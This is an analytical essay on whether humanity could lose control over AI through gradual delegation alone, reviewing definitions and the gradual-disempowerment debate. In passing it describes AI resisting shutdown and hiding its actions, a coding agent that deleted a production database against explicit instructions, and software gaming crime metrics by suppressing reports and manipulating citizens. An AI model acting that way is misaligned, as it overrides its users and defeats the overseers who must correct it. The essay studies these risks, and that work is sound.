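# Whether AI Can Escape Human Control Without Any Single System Acting Autonomously

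## What losing control means when no machine rebels

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means roughly that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Most of that writing concerns a system that works against the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. A less studied possibility is that people hand over decisions one at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed, and eventually find that they cannot take the decisions back, even though no system has disobeyed anyone. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen on a scale that matters, and some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means.

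Suppose a city benefits office with forty caseworkers and a long queue of claims buys software that puts the claims most likely to succeed first. Caseworkers still read every file and can ignore the ranking, and the manager can drop the software with no worse result than a longer queue. Over two years, the rankings match the caseworkers' decisions so often that the office lets the software decide claims itself and keeps the staff for appeals. The manager can still halt it. Doing so would cause months of delay, but the caseworkers know the rules and could take the work back. Then the budget shrinks, and the office dismisses everyone who could decide a claim by hand.

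The manager has the same legal powers she had at the start. She can switch the software off tomorrow, but she won't, because payments would stop and people would miss their rent. If she suspects that the software is too harsh on the self-employed, she can ask the vendor for a change, but she has nobody left to check whether it worked. The vendor can still alter the system, and the national ministry could hire and train new caseworkers, perhaps over two years, if it found the money. The office can do neither. At every stage, the software did what the office had bought it to do.

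One could argue that control slipped earlier, while all forty caseworkers were still at their desks. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person may stay responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgment by shifting their attention and confidence. In the worst version, the person is there mainly to take the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this arrangement. How often human reviewers end up in this position is an empirical question, but the possibility makes the number of people "in the loop" weak evidence of control.

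### Definitions with and without a defiant machine

Much later work starts from the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. Control is lost when one or more general-purpose systems (those that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

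The report then distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions and meaningful oversight stops, though no system resists. Oversight may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system and nothing obliges them to check. At the benefits office, people first trusted the system and later couldn't check it because the office had dismissed staff. The definition doesn't mention dismissing staff as a cause, but it easily could.

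The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, changed the wording. It defines control as the ability to "influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", which still includes adjusting or halting it, but drops the word "oversight". For a loss of control to count, regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", although the glossary keeps the older phrase about no clear path. The chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. Passive loss has a footnote and a glossary entry, which describes broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance. A separate chapter on human autonomy also covers part of this topic.

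The new phrase, "extremely costly", suits the passive case better than the old one did, because an institution that depends on a system usually has a clear path back but cannot accept the consequences of taking it. But nobody has specified a threshold for "extremely costly", and the phrase can also narrow the subject. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it to reserve the term "loss of control" for catastrophic and existential cases. One benefits office would not come close to qualifying, though a whole state run like that office might.

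Legal and policy definitions often require a system that departs from its instructions. California's law on large AI developers, *California SB 53* (2025), includes among its catastrophic risks a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which appears in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), describes a system that "diverges from authorised constraints" so far that its operator can neither prevent bad outcomes nor return it to a safe state. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists behaviours such as acting contrary to instructions, altering safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown, with a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity. None of these definitions would cover the benefits software, because it stays within its constraints and behaves predictably.

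The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's full definition, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because this wording is about people, it could arguably cover an office without caseworkers. But the next sentence lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Someone who used that list as a checklist would examine the model but not the office's staffing.

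Other documents explicitly include passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists passively ceding control alongside AI systems actively undermining it. It names gradual disempowerment as one route to losing control, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a category for loss of human agency whose definition begins with people delegating key decisions to AI. An entry from the software company Salesforce gives a mundane example, in which an AI system might send emails that no sales manager has reviewed.

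Defiance and loss of control can each occur without the other. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The system defied its instructions, but people regained control without difficulty, so Stix and colleagues think the case would count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under the 2025 report's. In the benefits office, the AI obeys perfectly, but people have no practical way to regain control.

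### What the best-known taxonomy leaves out

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could act on, so they reviewed 130 works and found 40 concrete scenarios. They kept only the 12 for which they could estimate the economic damage. Four of those end in human extinction. They used the 12 scenarios to build a scale that runs from "deviation" (some harm, easily contained) through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent.

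Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment off the scale, citing its "uncertain nature" in a footnote. Their method needs an outcome with a dollar value, and nobody knows how to put one on a slow transfer of influence. The scale has two axes, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but for lack of data they used the same dollar estimate for both. A process that does little damage in any one year but is nearly impossible to reverse therefore has no natural place on the chart. Leaving disempowerment out seems reasonable for people who plan for emergencies, and Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be the perfect measure, but the omission is not evidence that a slow loss of control is unlikely.

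In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence so far. However, they examined only active loss and set passive and delegated routes aside. They concentrated on systems that seek power because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably, and this reason deserves weight. People who worry about passive loss would answer that institutions can also resist correction, even when the software does not.

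### Delegating, depending and being unable to go back

Discussions of passive loss tend to conflate three conditions that can occur separately. Delegation means giving a system or another party a decision that a person used to make. Institutional dependence means an organisation can no longer do its work at acceptable cost without a given system. The third condition, being unable to take back a delegated decision, is worse than the other two.

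When the software decided claims and caseworkers handled appeals, the benefits office delegated heavily but did not yet depend on the software. An organisation can also depend on something without delegating anything to it. No office could pay benefits for long without electricity, but the power grid decides no claims. Dependence also varies in degree, because a ministry may be able to undo in two years what one manager cannot undo this month.

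So delegation that a person can revoke is not loss of control, however extensive it is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose classification Uuk and colleagues adopt, uses the term differently. He distinguishes four types of control, from "explicit" control, where the system follows direct orders, to "delegated" control, where it acts on an estimate of what people would approve without waiting for commands. He holds that full delegation would itself be loss of control, since the system would no longer follow human commands or intentions. That follows only if people cannot withdraw the delegation. A manager who can cancel the arrangement without unacceptable harm, and who would notice if she needed to, has kept control in the 2025 report's sense even if she has not made a decision in months.

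The existence of an off switch does little to show that people are in control, so the useful test is what would happen the day after someone pressed it.

### Most people, or everyone

"People lost control" can mean that most people lost it or that everyone did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and treats individuals, organised groups and humanity as separate cases. In the invented example, the claimants never had much control, the office lost what it had, and the vendor and the ministry kept theirs. If the same happened in every public service in a country, most people might have no practical way to change how the state treats them, while a few executives and ministers still would. This would be power concentration, in which control passes to a small group. It would not meet the 2025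 report's definition of loss of control, which requires the systems to be outside anyone's control.

The stronger reading, that nobody could change course, not even the executives, needs much more evidence. The weaker reading requires showing only that voters, workers and ordinary institutions have no usable means of altering the systems, while the stronger one also requires showing that the vendors and governments could not do so if they tried. The remedies differ too, since under the weaker reading there is still someone to take control back from.

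Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which nobody planned and no system is directing. But they define control very broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They acknowledge that losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time, so it is fairly easy to show that AI could cause one. The narrower sense, the ability to oversee, adjust and halt, is better for testing whether anything new is happening.

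### Autonomous, misaligned, locked in

"Autonomous" causes a good deal of confusion because people use it in two senses. In the ordinary technical sense, a system is autonomous if it acts without step-by-step instruction. The 2026 report's glossary describes an AI agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight", using tools, creating files or passing tasks to other agents. Benefits software that collects documents, writes to claimants and issues payments by itself would be highly autonomous in this sense, even if it pursued only the task it was given. When people ask whether control could be lost with no system acting autonomously, they usually mean with no system pursuing aims of its own against the people it works for.

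A system that did that would be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users want. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, which is surely true of the developer's control over the model. But alignment does not help the benefits manager, who could shut her software down but would then have nobody to do the work. Barrett and colleagues make the general point, taken from safety engineering, that an organisation as a whole could become hazardous even if every AI in it operated exactly as trained.

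Lock-in means that a choice stays in place because switching is too difficult or expensive for each user, even if another choice would be better for all. If every benefits office in the country used the same vendor's file format, each office might want to switch, but none could manage to go first.

With the terms fixed, three positions remain. One is that people could lose control through delegation alone, by a series of sensible steps that together allow no return. A rival position puts the real danger elsewhere, in misaligned AI or in a few powerful people who use AI to get their way, and regards slow drift as a distraction or as a symptom of those. On the remaining view, societies will notice what is happening and resist, as they have with other technologies. The people who hold these positions disagree mainly on six questions:

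1. Do widely used technologies become hard to change?
2. When have societies managed to restrain or replace a technology, and did they do it in time?
3. Does competition force institutions to hand over more decisions than they would choose to?
4. Do human supervisors keep real control of automated decisions, or only the formal kind?
5. Can an institution withdraw an AI system it has come to depend on?
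6. Would ordinary people keep political power if nobody needed their labour?

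## The view that control can be lost through delegation alone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any AI system trying to take power. Machines would become the better or cheaper choice for almost everything people do for one another, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Institutions that no longer needed people would gradually stop serving them.

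The benefits manager couldn't take her decisions back. This argument starts with why an institution like hers serves people tolerably well in the first place. It does so partly because claimants can vote, appeal and complain. But the office also relied on caseworkers, who might have refused a cruel instruction or leaked it to a newspaper, and it belonged to a state that wanted claimants back in work and paying tax. Automation can remove both the caseworkers and the state's interest in claimants' work and taxes while leaving every formal right in place.

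Kulveit and colleagues apply the AI research term "aligned" to institutions. An economy is aligned in this sense to the extent that it rewards and produces what people want. Voting and consumer choice align institutions explicitly. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation.

### Six claims and a missing premise

The argument rests on six claims, some of which describe the present while others predict:

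1. Large societal systems, such as governments and markets, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. (Present.)
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human actions, such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. (Present.)
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. (Prediction.)
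4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively. (The first half is about the present, the second a prediction.)
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others. (Present.)
6. If several of them drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. (Prediction, and the conclusion.)

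The conclusion also needs a premise that isn't on the list, that AI will replace people on this scale. The claim about reliance is only conditional. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually lose their places to those who don't. This extends the argument from most people losing control to everybody losing it. On this view, a chief executive who wants to keep people in charge has almost as little choice as her staff, because a rival without her scruples will take her customers.

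Implicit alignment is hard to test. "Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent, so the paper's historical evidence is indirect. States have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, sometimes within a few years of seeming quite civilised, which shows that institutions can turn on people. But all of those states still relied on human beings, so people kept some influence, and regimes that couldn't meet basic needs eventually collapsed. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

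Slave economies needed their labourers and still brutalised them, so being needed doesn't secure decent treatment. The history supports something like a limit on how badly rulers can treat the people they live off before they destroy them. The view predicts that AI will remove this limit.

### The economy

Most adults have influence over companies because companies need their spending and their labour. Spending is the explicit channel, since a company that makes things nobody wants fails. Labour is an implicit channel, because a firm that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its workforce ruins its own revenue. AI replaces the labour, and then much of the human judgement about what to invest in and what to buy. As wages shrink relative to the economy, so does the share of spending that responds to what people want.

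Economists tend to object that there is no fixed stock of jobs. Duvenaud accepts this, along with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In principle, people would always be employable at some wage, but that wage could be too low to live on. If an AI system can do an hour's bookkeeping for fifty cents, a human bookkeeper can still find clients by charging less, and both sides benefit. Even that assumes hiring people takes no extra effort. Duvenaud compares adults in such an economy to twelve-year-olds, whom firms wouldn't want at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it.

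He expects the same attitude to spread to important work. Once machines operate better than surgeons do, a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless, however fond people are of human surgeons. The argument works well for surgery, where people broadly agree on what success is. It is less convincing for work in which the client wants a person, such as much teaching and care, though the authors would point out that AI already competes there too. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, thought economists had good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take quite a while, but he saw this as delaying the outcome rather than refuting the argument.

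### Culture

Culture is the hardest of the three to understand. Until now, people have made culture, passed it on and lived with the results, so a group whose customs harmed it enough tended to shrink or fall to a group with more useful ones. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect which he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The sect no longer exists, in large part because of a crusade, which is arguably his point. He thinks this check was already weakening before AI because people are richer than they were and increasingly share one global culture, so a bad custom no longer ruins those who hold it.

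AI would weaken the check further. Machines could produce ideas and pass them to one another, so a norm could spread without having to suit any human. People would also spend much of the day talking to machines and pick up ideas from them. Duvenaud thinks the default opinions of chatbots are becoming something people fight over politically, much as Wikipedia articles used to be.

His present-day illustration is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and the makers know what they are doing, but any maker who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving each maker a perfectly obedient AI assistant would not change what the market rewards. The example shows how a market can serve people badly without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that culture could drift away from people altogether, because a clickbait video still has to appeal to a person for the second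 it takes to click.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out policy. Duvenaud thinks citizens' direct control over the state is weak even now. He argues that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three hundred years mainly because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to produce growth, which enabled states to defend themselves.

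AI could supply a state's revenue, soldiers and officials. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented, and some states that live on oil income are already close to this position. This could happen without anyone abolishing elections. Breaking up a demonstration currently takes several hundred people who are willing to carry out the order, but with automated police it would take only the person who gives it.

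Duvenaud also argues, more speculatively, that if people had no jobs and lived on a state payment, campaigning for a bigger payment would be the only way to get ahead, and many would become more or less full-time activists. In his account, governments would find them a destabilising nuisance, and countries that shut them out would have an advantage over countries that didn't. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because a population of full-time activists would seem to have some influence. The argument works only if the state can safely ignore them, which depends on whether it needs them.

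### Getting richer while losing influence

On this view, disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may have as much as before or more, but their share of the whole shrinks until their preferences hardly affect the course of events. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need.

People's income can rise while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that people receive 60 per cent of an economy's income, and that over thirty years their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. Their share falls to 6 per cent. The rest may formally belong to human shareholders, but if companies that pay out their profits grow more slowly than companies that reinvest them in machines, most of it will go into more machines. Duvenaud describes the result as growth for growth's sake, which no one in particular wanted.

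Relative disempowerment would be hard to campaign against, because nearly every household would be doing better than its parents did. But it can turn into absolute disempowerment through higher prices. People need land, energy and food, and in the example they would be bidding for them against buyers with more than fifteen times their income. If machine industry wanted the same land and electricity, a doubled income might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence could lead to extinction in this way without anyone wishing people harm. The last step is the easiest to doubt, because a small share of an enormous economy would feed everybody if people could keep it. Their answer is that people would have no means left of keeping it.

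### Why one institution would not rescue another

A democratic state might step in to protect people from the economy, but economic pressure can also change the state. Voters may want laws that keep people in work, while companies that profit from AI have reason to spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they profit more and have more to spend next time.

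Even a rescue that works creates another difficulty, because it shifts the burden onto a different institution. Suppose the state taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone a decent income. People now rely on the state for what they used to get from the labour market, and the state needs them less than their employers did. It must also stay aligned with their interests for longer and under more strain.

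One could object that interdependence should spread repairs as readily as damage. A healthy state can repair an economy, and a culture that values human judgement can repair a state. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a reason why damage would spread more easily, and they give a financial one, that replacing people is profitable while protecting them costs money. That seems right for a single company or country under pressure. It is less obvious for a whole society, which has often paid for things its companies wouldn't.

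Duvenaud regards good advice from AI as the biggest reason for hope. If the systems really are on their users' side, they will notice that people are losing influence and suggest what to do about it. He gives two reasons why this may not be enough. First, people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and as employees do when they watch their company become bureaucratic. Second, governments may not permit ordinary people to have AI that would help them organise effectively against the government. He imagines officials having systems that do whatever they are told, while civilians have restricted versions. This second worry is not about delegation alone, because it involves somebody deliberately keeping power. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose main concern is people using AI to seize power, has pressed Duvenaud and his co-authors on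 this sort of point, and they have replied. Duvenaud says it isn't at all clear whether the harmful pressures or the better advice would win in the long run.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Paul Christiano (2019) described the idea before it had its current name. His essay *What failure looks like* sets out two ways AI could go badly wrong without a malicious superintelligence taking everyone by surprise. Part I is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. If Alice's campaign wants Bob's vote, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. There is no quick score for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Because machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies against a score, it will help far more with getting Bob's vote than with helping him think. Christiano expects this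 gap to widen across society.

One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A city might judge its police by the number of burglaries residents report. The police then buy software that assigns patrols, runs the reporting line and drafts replies to victims, and the vendor tunes it every month to lower that number. Some changes that lower it are good policing, such as sending patrols to the right streets at the right hours. But a longer online form also lowers it, as does a reply that mentions how seldom the police recover stolen goods. The tuning keeps whatever lowers the number, even if nobody at the vendor thought of it, and discouraging a report is usually easier than preventing a burglary.

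Then the council notices that insurers are paying for more burglaries than the police have on file. It adds a survey asking residents how safe they feel, and the software turns out to be good at writing reassuring messages. The council orders an audit of complaints, but there are too many for people to read, so it buys a second system to audit them and judges that system on a number as well.

Christiano thinks repairs like these would work for a while, but would stop working once they became too complicated for human reasoning and had to be found by trial and error, guided by another measurable target. He imagines law enforcement eventually hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling secure. Much of the public would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but he expects their pushes for reform to be poorly directed. Elites would be unsure whether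 things were going badly, because people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

People manipulated crime figures long before they had machine learning, and Christiano admits that in the short term the process would look much like corporate lobbying. His argument therefore depends on machines finding such tricks faster than people can notice and forbid them, and getting better at hiding them. This is plausible for software that someone retunes every month against a crude target. It is less clear for newer systems that follow written instructions, because people could tell them not to discourage people from reporting crimes, though these systems are also trained against scores.

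Christiano's version also differs from the later one in what it assumes about the AI. He describes what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. The burglary software is arguably misaligned in this way, since the city wanted fewer burglaries. Kulveit and colleagues say the trouble would persist even if intent alignment were solved. They keep Christiano's claim that AI will pursue existing bad rewards more effectively, and add a reason why those rewards weren't worse to begin with. Part II of Christiano's essay deals with systems that seek influence for themselves, which is active loss of control.

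### A market with nobody at the wheel

Two years later, Andrew Critch (2021) gave competition a central role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He imagines companies adopting AI tools that help managers run their firms. The tools work so well that managers automate most of their own jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind, and soon the mostly automated ones trade largely with each other, in materials, construction and precision manufacturing. Critch calls this network the production web. Its companies give the human workers they replace very generous retirement packages, and sell people an abundance of cheap goods.

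Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to show harm in court, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. It slowly uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

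Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give in. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. He calls such a process robust and "agent-agnostic" because it runs much the same way whoever performs each step.

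If that is right, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, because another would take its place. Critch thinks that such interventions and reducing the competitive pressure itself are both valuable and probably necessary, but he doesn't say how much pressure is tolerable. The repeated endings are limited evidence because he wrote all of them. They show that the order of events needn't matter if competition is strong enough throughout, but how strong it is in real industries is a factual question they can't settle.

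The production web also involves some misalignment. Nobody chose the companies' "true objectives", which are opaque products of training, and by the end the companies' facilities are well defended. Kulveit and colleagues keep Critch's competitive pressure but don't need unchosen objectives, since their companies could pursue exactly the profits their owners asked for.

### Accumulating damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which advanced AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers, which other writers usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy. Society could survive each one alone,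 but together they weaken trust, markets and democratic institutions. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

Because both accounts describe gradual change, people tend to group them together, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) does in criticising them. But the processes differ. Kasirzadeh's includes deliberate attacks by people and ends in breakdown, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions may keep working well for someone or something other than the public. The two accounts also suggest different warning signs. If she is right, institutions should become more fragile, and small shocks should do more damage than they used to. On the other account, institutions would perform better each year while depending less on people, which an observer watching only for breakdowns would miss.

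### Four kinds of remedy, and no plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four groups of responses, including measurement, limits on AI's influence, and ways to strengthen people's own influence. Measurement is the easiest, and could track how much of the economy AI accounts for separately from labour and ordinary capital, or how many major corporate decisions it makes. Limits could include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, or taxing AI revenue to support human participation. Ways to strengthen people's influence include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests at machine speed.

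The last group, called system-wide alignment, is closer to a research field that doesn't exist yet. Technical alignment researchers mostly study how to make one AI system do what one person or company wants. System-wide alignment would be the study of how a whole society of people, companies and AI systems could keep producing what people want, even when each participant is under pressure to do something else.

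Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and they repeat this in the version that appeared later in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their own premises explain the lack of a plan. Limits on AI put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage, so competitors would have to agree to them. AI delegates would represent people's interests, but using them means delegating still more. Measurement avoids both problems and would also help to settle whether the argument is correct, which makes it attractive even to someone who thinks the rest is exaggerated.

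### How the view developed in 2026

Later work has mostly extended the idea rather than tested it. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay from 2026, looks at how people already lose influence without AI and sorts the causes into competition, standardisation and centralisation. Each trades some human influence for efficiency or reliability, and the trade is harmful only under certain conditions, such as when nobody can reverse it. Competition with some slack lets people keep their values, but when it is fierce, those who do so lose out. Standard procedures help most people but fail those they don't fit.

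The essay's discussion of centralisation comes closest to describing passive loss of control. When a central body does things for people, they have less reason to understand how those things work or to use whatever power they still have. They lose influence in practice because the arrangement is convenient, even though they formally lose nothing. The essay says that the links in the framework rest largely on intuition and that nobody has carefully tested the framework against past transitions. The framework also counts authoritarian rule, arms races and crowded job markets as disempowerment, which makes disempowerment easier to find but the distinctive claim about AI harder to isolate.

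*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) focuses on one cause, short-sighted policy, which lets institutions lose capacity until they can no longer feasibly recover it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The benefits office lost capacity in this way when it dismissed its caseworkers to meet a budget. Researchers have also begun to ask what a stable and tolerable end state would look like. *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria*, which announces a May 2026 meeting in Berkeley, raises the question of how political systems could adapt to a world in which humans are no longer necessary.

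By the autumn, the idea had reached a general audience. A researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) called it "a civilization-scale problem". The following day, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the 2025 paper alongside an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. It cautioned that the wider loss of influence was possible but had not been measured. The caution is fair, since employees who move into supervision have delegated work but haven't necessarily lost control of it.

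### The premises that carry the most weight

Parts of the argument could be wrong without undermining the rest. Even if people continued to shape culture, a state that no longer needed its citizens would still be dangerous. Even if AI were no better than people at pursuing bad incentives, institutions could still drift away from human interests once they stopped relying on people. The narrower claim about control also doesn't depend on the final step to catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control without going extinct.

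The argument depends most on its premise about implicit alignment. If states treat people well mainly because of elections, courts and shared morality, and these would survive the end of most paid work, then replacing workers is a serious economic problem with a political remedy. The premise about replacement matters almost as much, and it has to hold very widely. If an economy still needed a third of its adults for work that machines couldn't do, those adults would keep a good deal of bargaining power, though the other two thirds might not. Competition must also be strong enough to harm nearly everyone who holds back from delegating, including large countries acting together. Otherwise people could decide to stay involved and accept the losses.

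Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, during which much of the military may become automated and people lose touch with the state, followed by something much faster, such as a coup. The paper claims that a similar loss of control could happen through delegation alone, without a coup, but doesn't predict that it will.

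## The view that the real danger is misaligned AI or a few powerful people

Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument for gradual disempowerment. He agrees that people who can no longer sell their labour could lose most of their influence without anyone planning it, but he doesn't think this is a separate danger. In 2025, after a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he set out a dilemma in published notes that he called very rough. If everyone loses power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, then the AI was probably misaligned, because otherwise those people would have used it to protect themselves. If the AI does what its owners want, then the owners still have power, and everybody else has lost it through power concentration.

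Davidson leaves open a third possibility, but says he hasn't heard of a scenario that involves no misalignment, leaves no human in charge, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the last condition is too strict, since a danger can deserve attention without matching the worst ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his wording.

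The two sides also mean different things by "aligned", though they disagree about more than the definition. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, uses the word in a fairly ordinary sense, for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like that. He would concede Davidson's point if "aligned" meant something much more ambitious, such as AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson replied that alignment in the ordinary sense would be enough to make him far less worried.

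### Who gets the income

When machines do all the work, nobody earns wages, and income goes to the people who own the machines. Davidson sees no reason why competition would make them give up ownership, because an owner can keep up with her rivals by telling her AI to earn as much as possible and never checking on it again. Society would be very unequal, but some people would be enormously rich.

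The law might one day let AI systems earn their own wages. Davidson has two answers to this. People can build computing hardware quickly, so the supply of AI workers would grow until their wages roughly covered the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they did earn more, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to people. David Duvenaud doubts both answers. He says the first would also imply that no company could ever grow, because competition would push its revenue down to its expenses, yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build a lasting lead. He also expects machine businesses to be as hard to tax as corporations, because they could blur the line between what they consume and what they invest. Davidson granted that this was a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer.

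Kulveit replied that property rights feel solid in the United States and Britain, but they hold because a state enforces them, so someone who lives entirely off shares relies on that state for everything. Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now. Duvenaud answered that a person who loses her savings today can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. With no jobs, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This seems right for most people, but it doesn't explain why the state would turn on the largest owners, who would presumably have some say in what it did.

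Some of the replies even support Davidson's argument. Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025, however good their advice, and that nobody had set out to exclude them. But they lost out to other people who did have access, and the same rules would keep out most AI systems. His better example, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. The new wealth still went largely to others, and as far as Duvenaud understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. This shows that a ruling class can lose its position without anyone confiscating its property, although the aristocrats also lost out to other people.

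### Who shapes people's tastes

Davidson expects people who have money to keep their influence over culture. AI may write nearly all books and films, but if people are paying for them, the producers have to please those people. He admits that some of this material will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects the damage to be limited, because people who get hooked will visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including the next generation, will copy those who avoided it.

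Kulveit thinks this takes people's tastes as given, as economists usually do, even though tastes come largely from culture. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore also shapes what customers want. His example is anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, that influence right-wing political discussion on American Twitter. He says they even influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems making the culture, which weakens the comparison. Duvenaud replied that human ownership hasn't prevented clickbait, and that the "owner" may be a company whose shareholders have no opinion about the content.

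Kulveit and Duvenaud seem to have the stronger argument here. Imitation protects people only if the harm becomes visible soon enough to put others off. It might protect them from compulsive phone use, but it would work badly against an idea that made people happier for thirty years while causing them to lose their influence, because those who held it would seem worth copying.

People may also come to want things on an AI system's behalf. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many users had become attached to it that the company backed down. Duvenaud sees this as an early sign that people will campaign to give resources to AI, though he told 80,000 Hours that it wasn't disempowerment in itself, since people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. If people's votes and vetoes still matter later on, he expects strong pressure to build machines that can change those people's minds.

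### Officials with honest advisers

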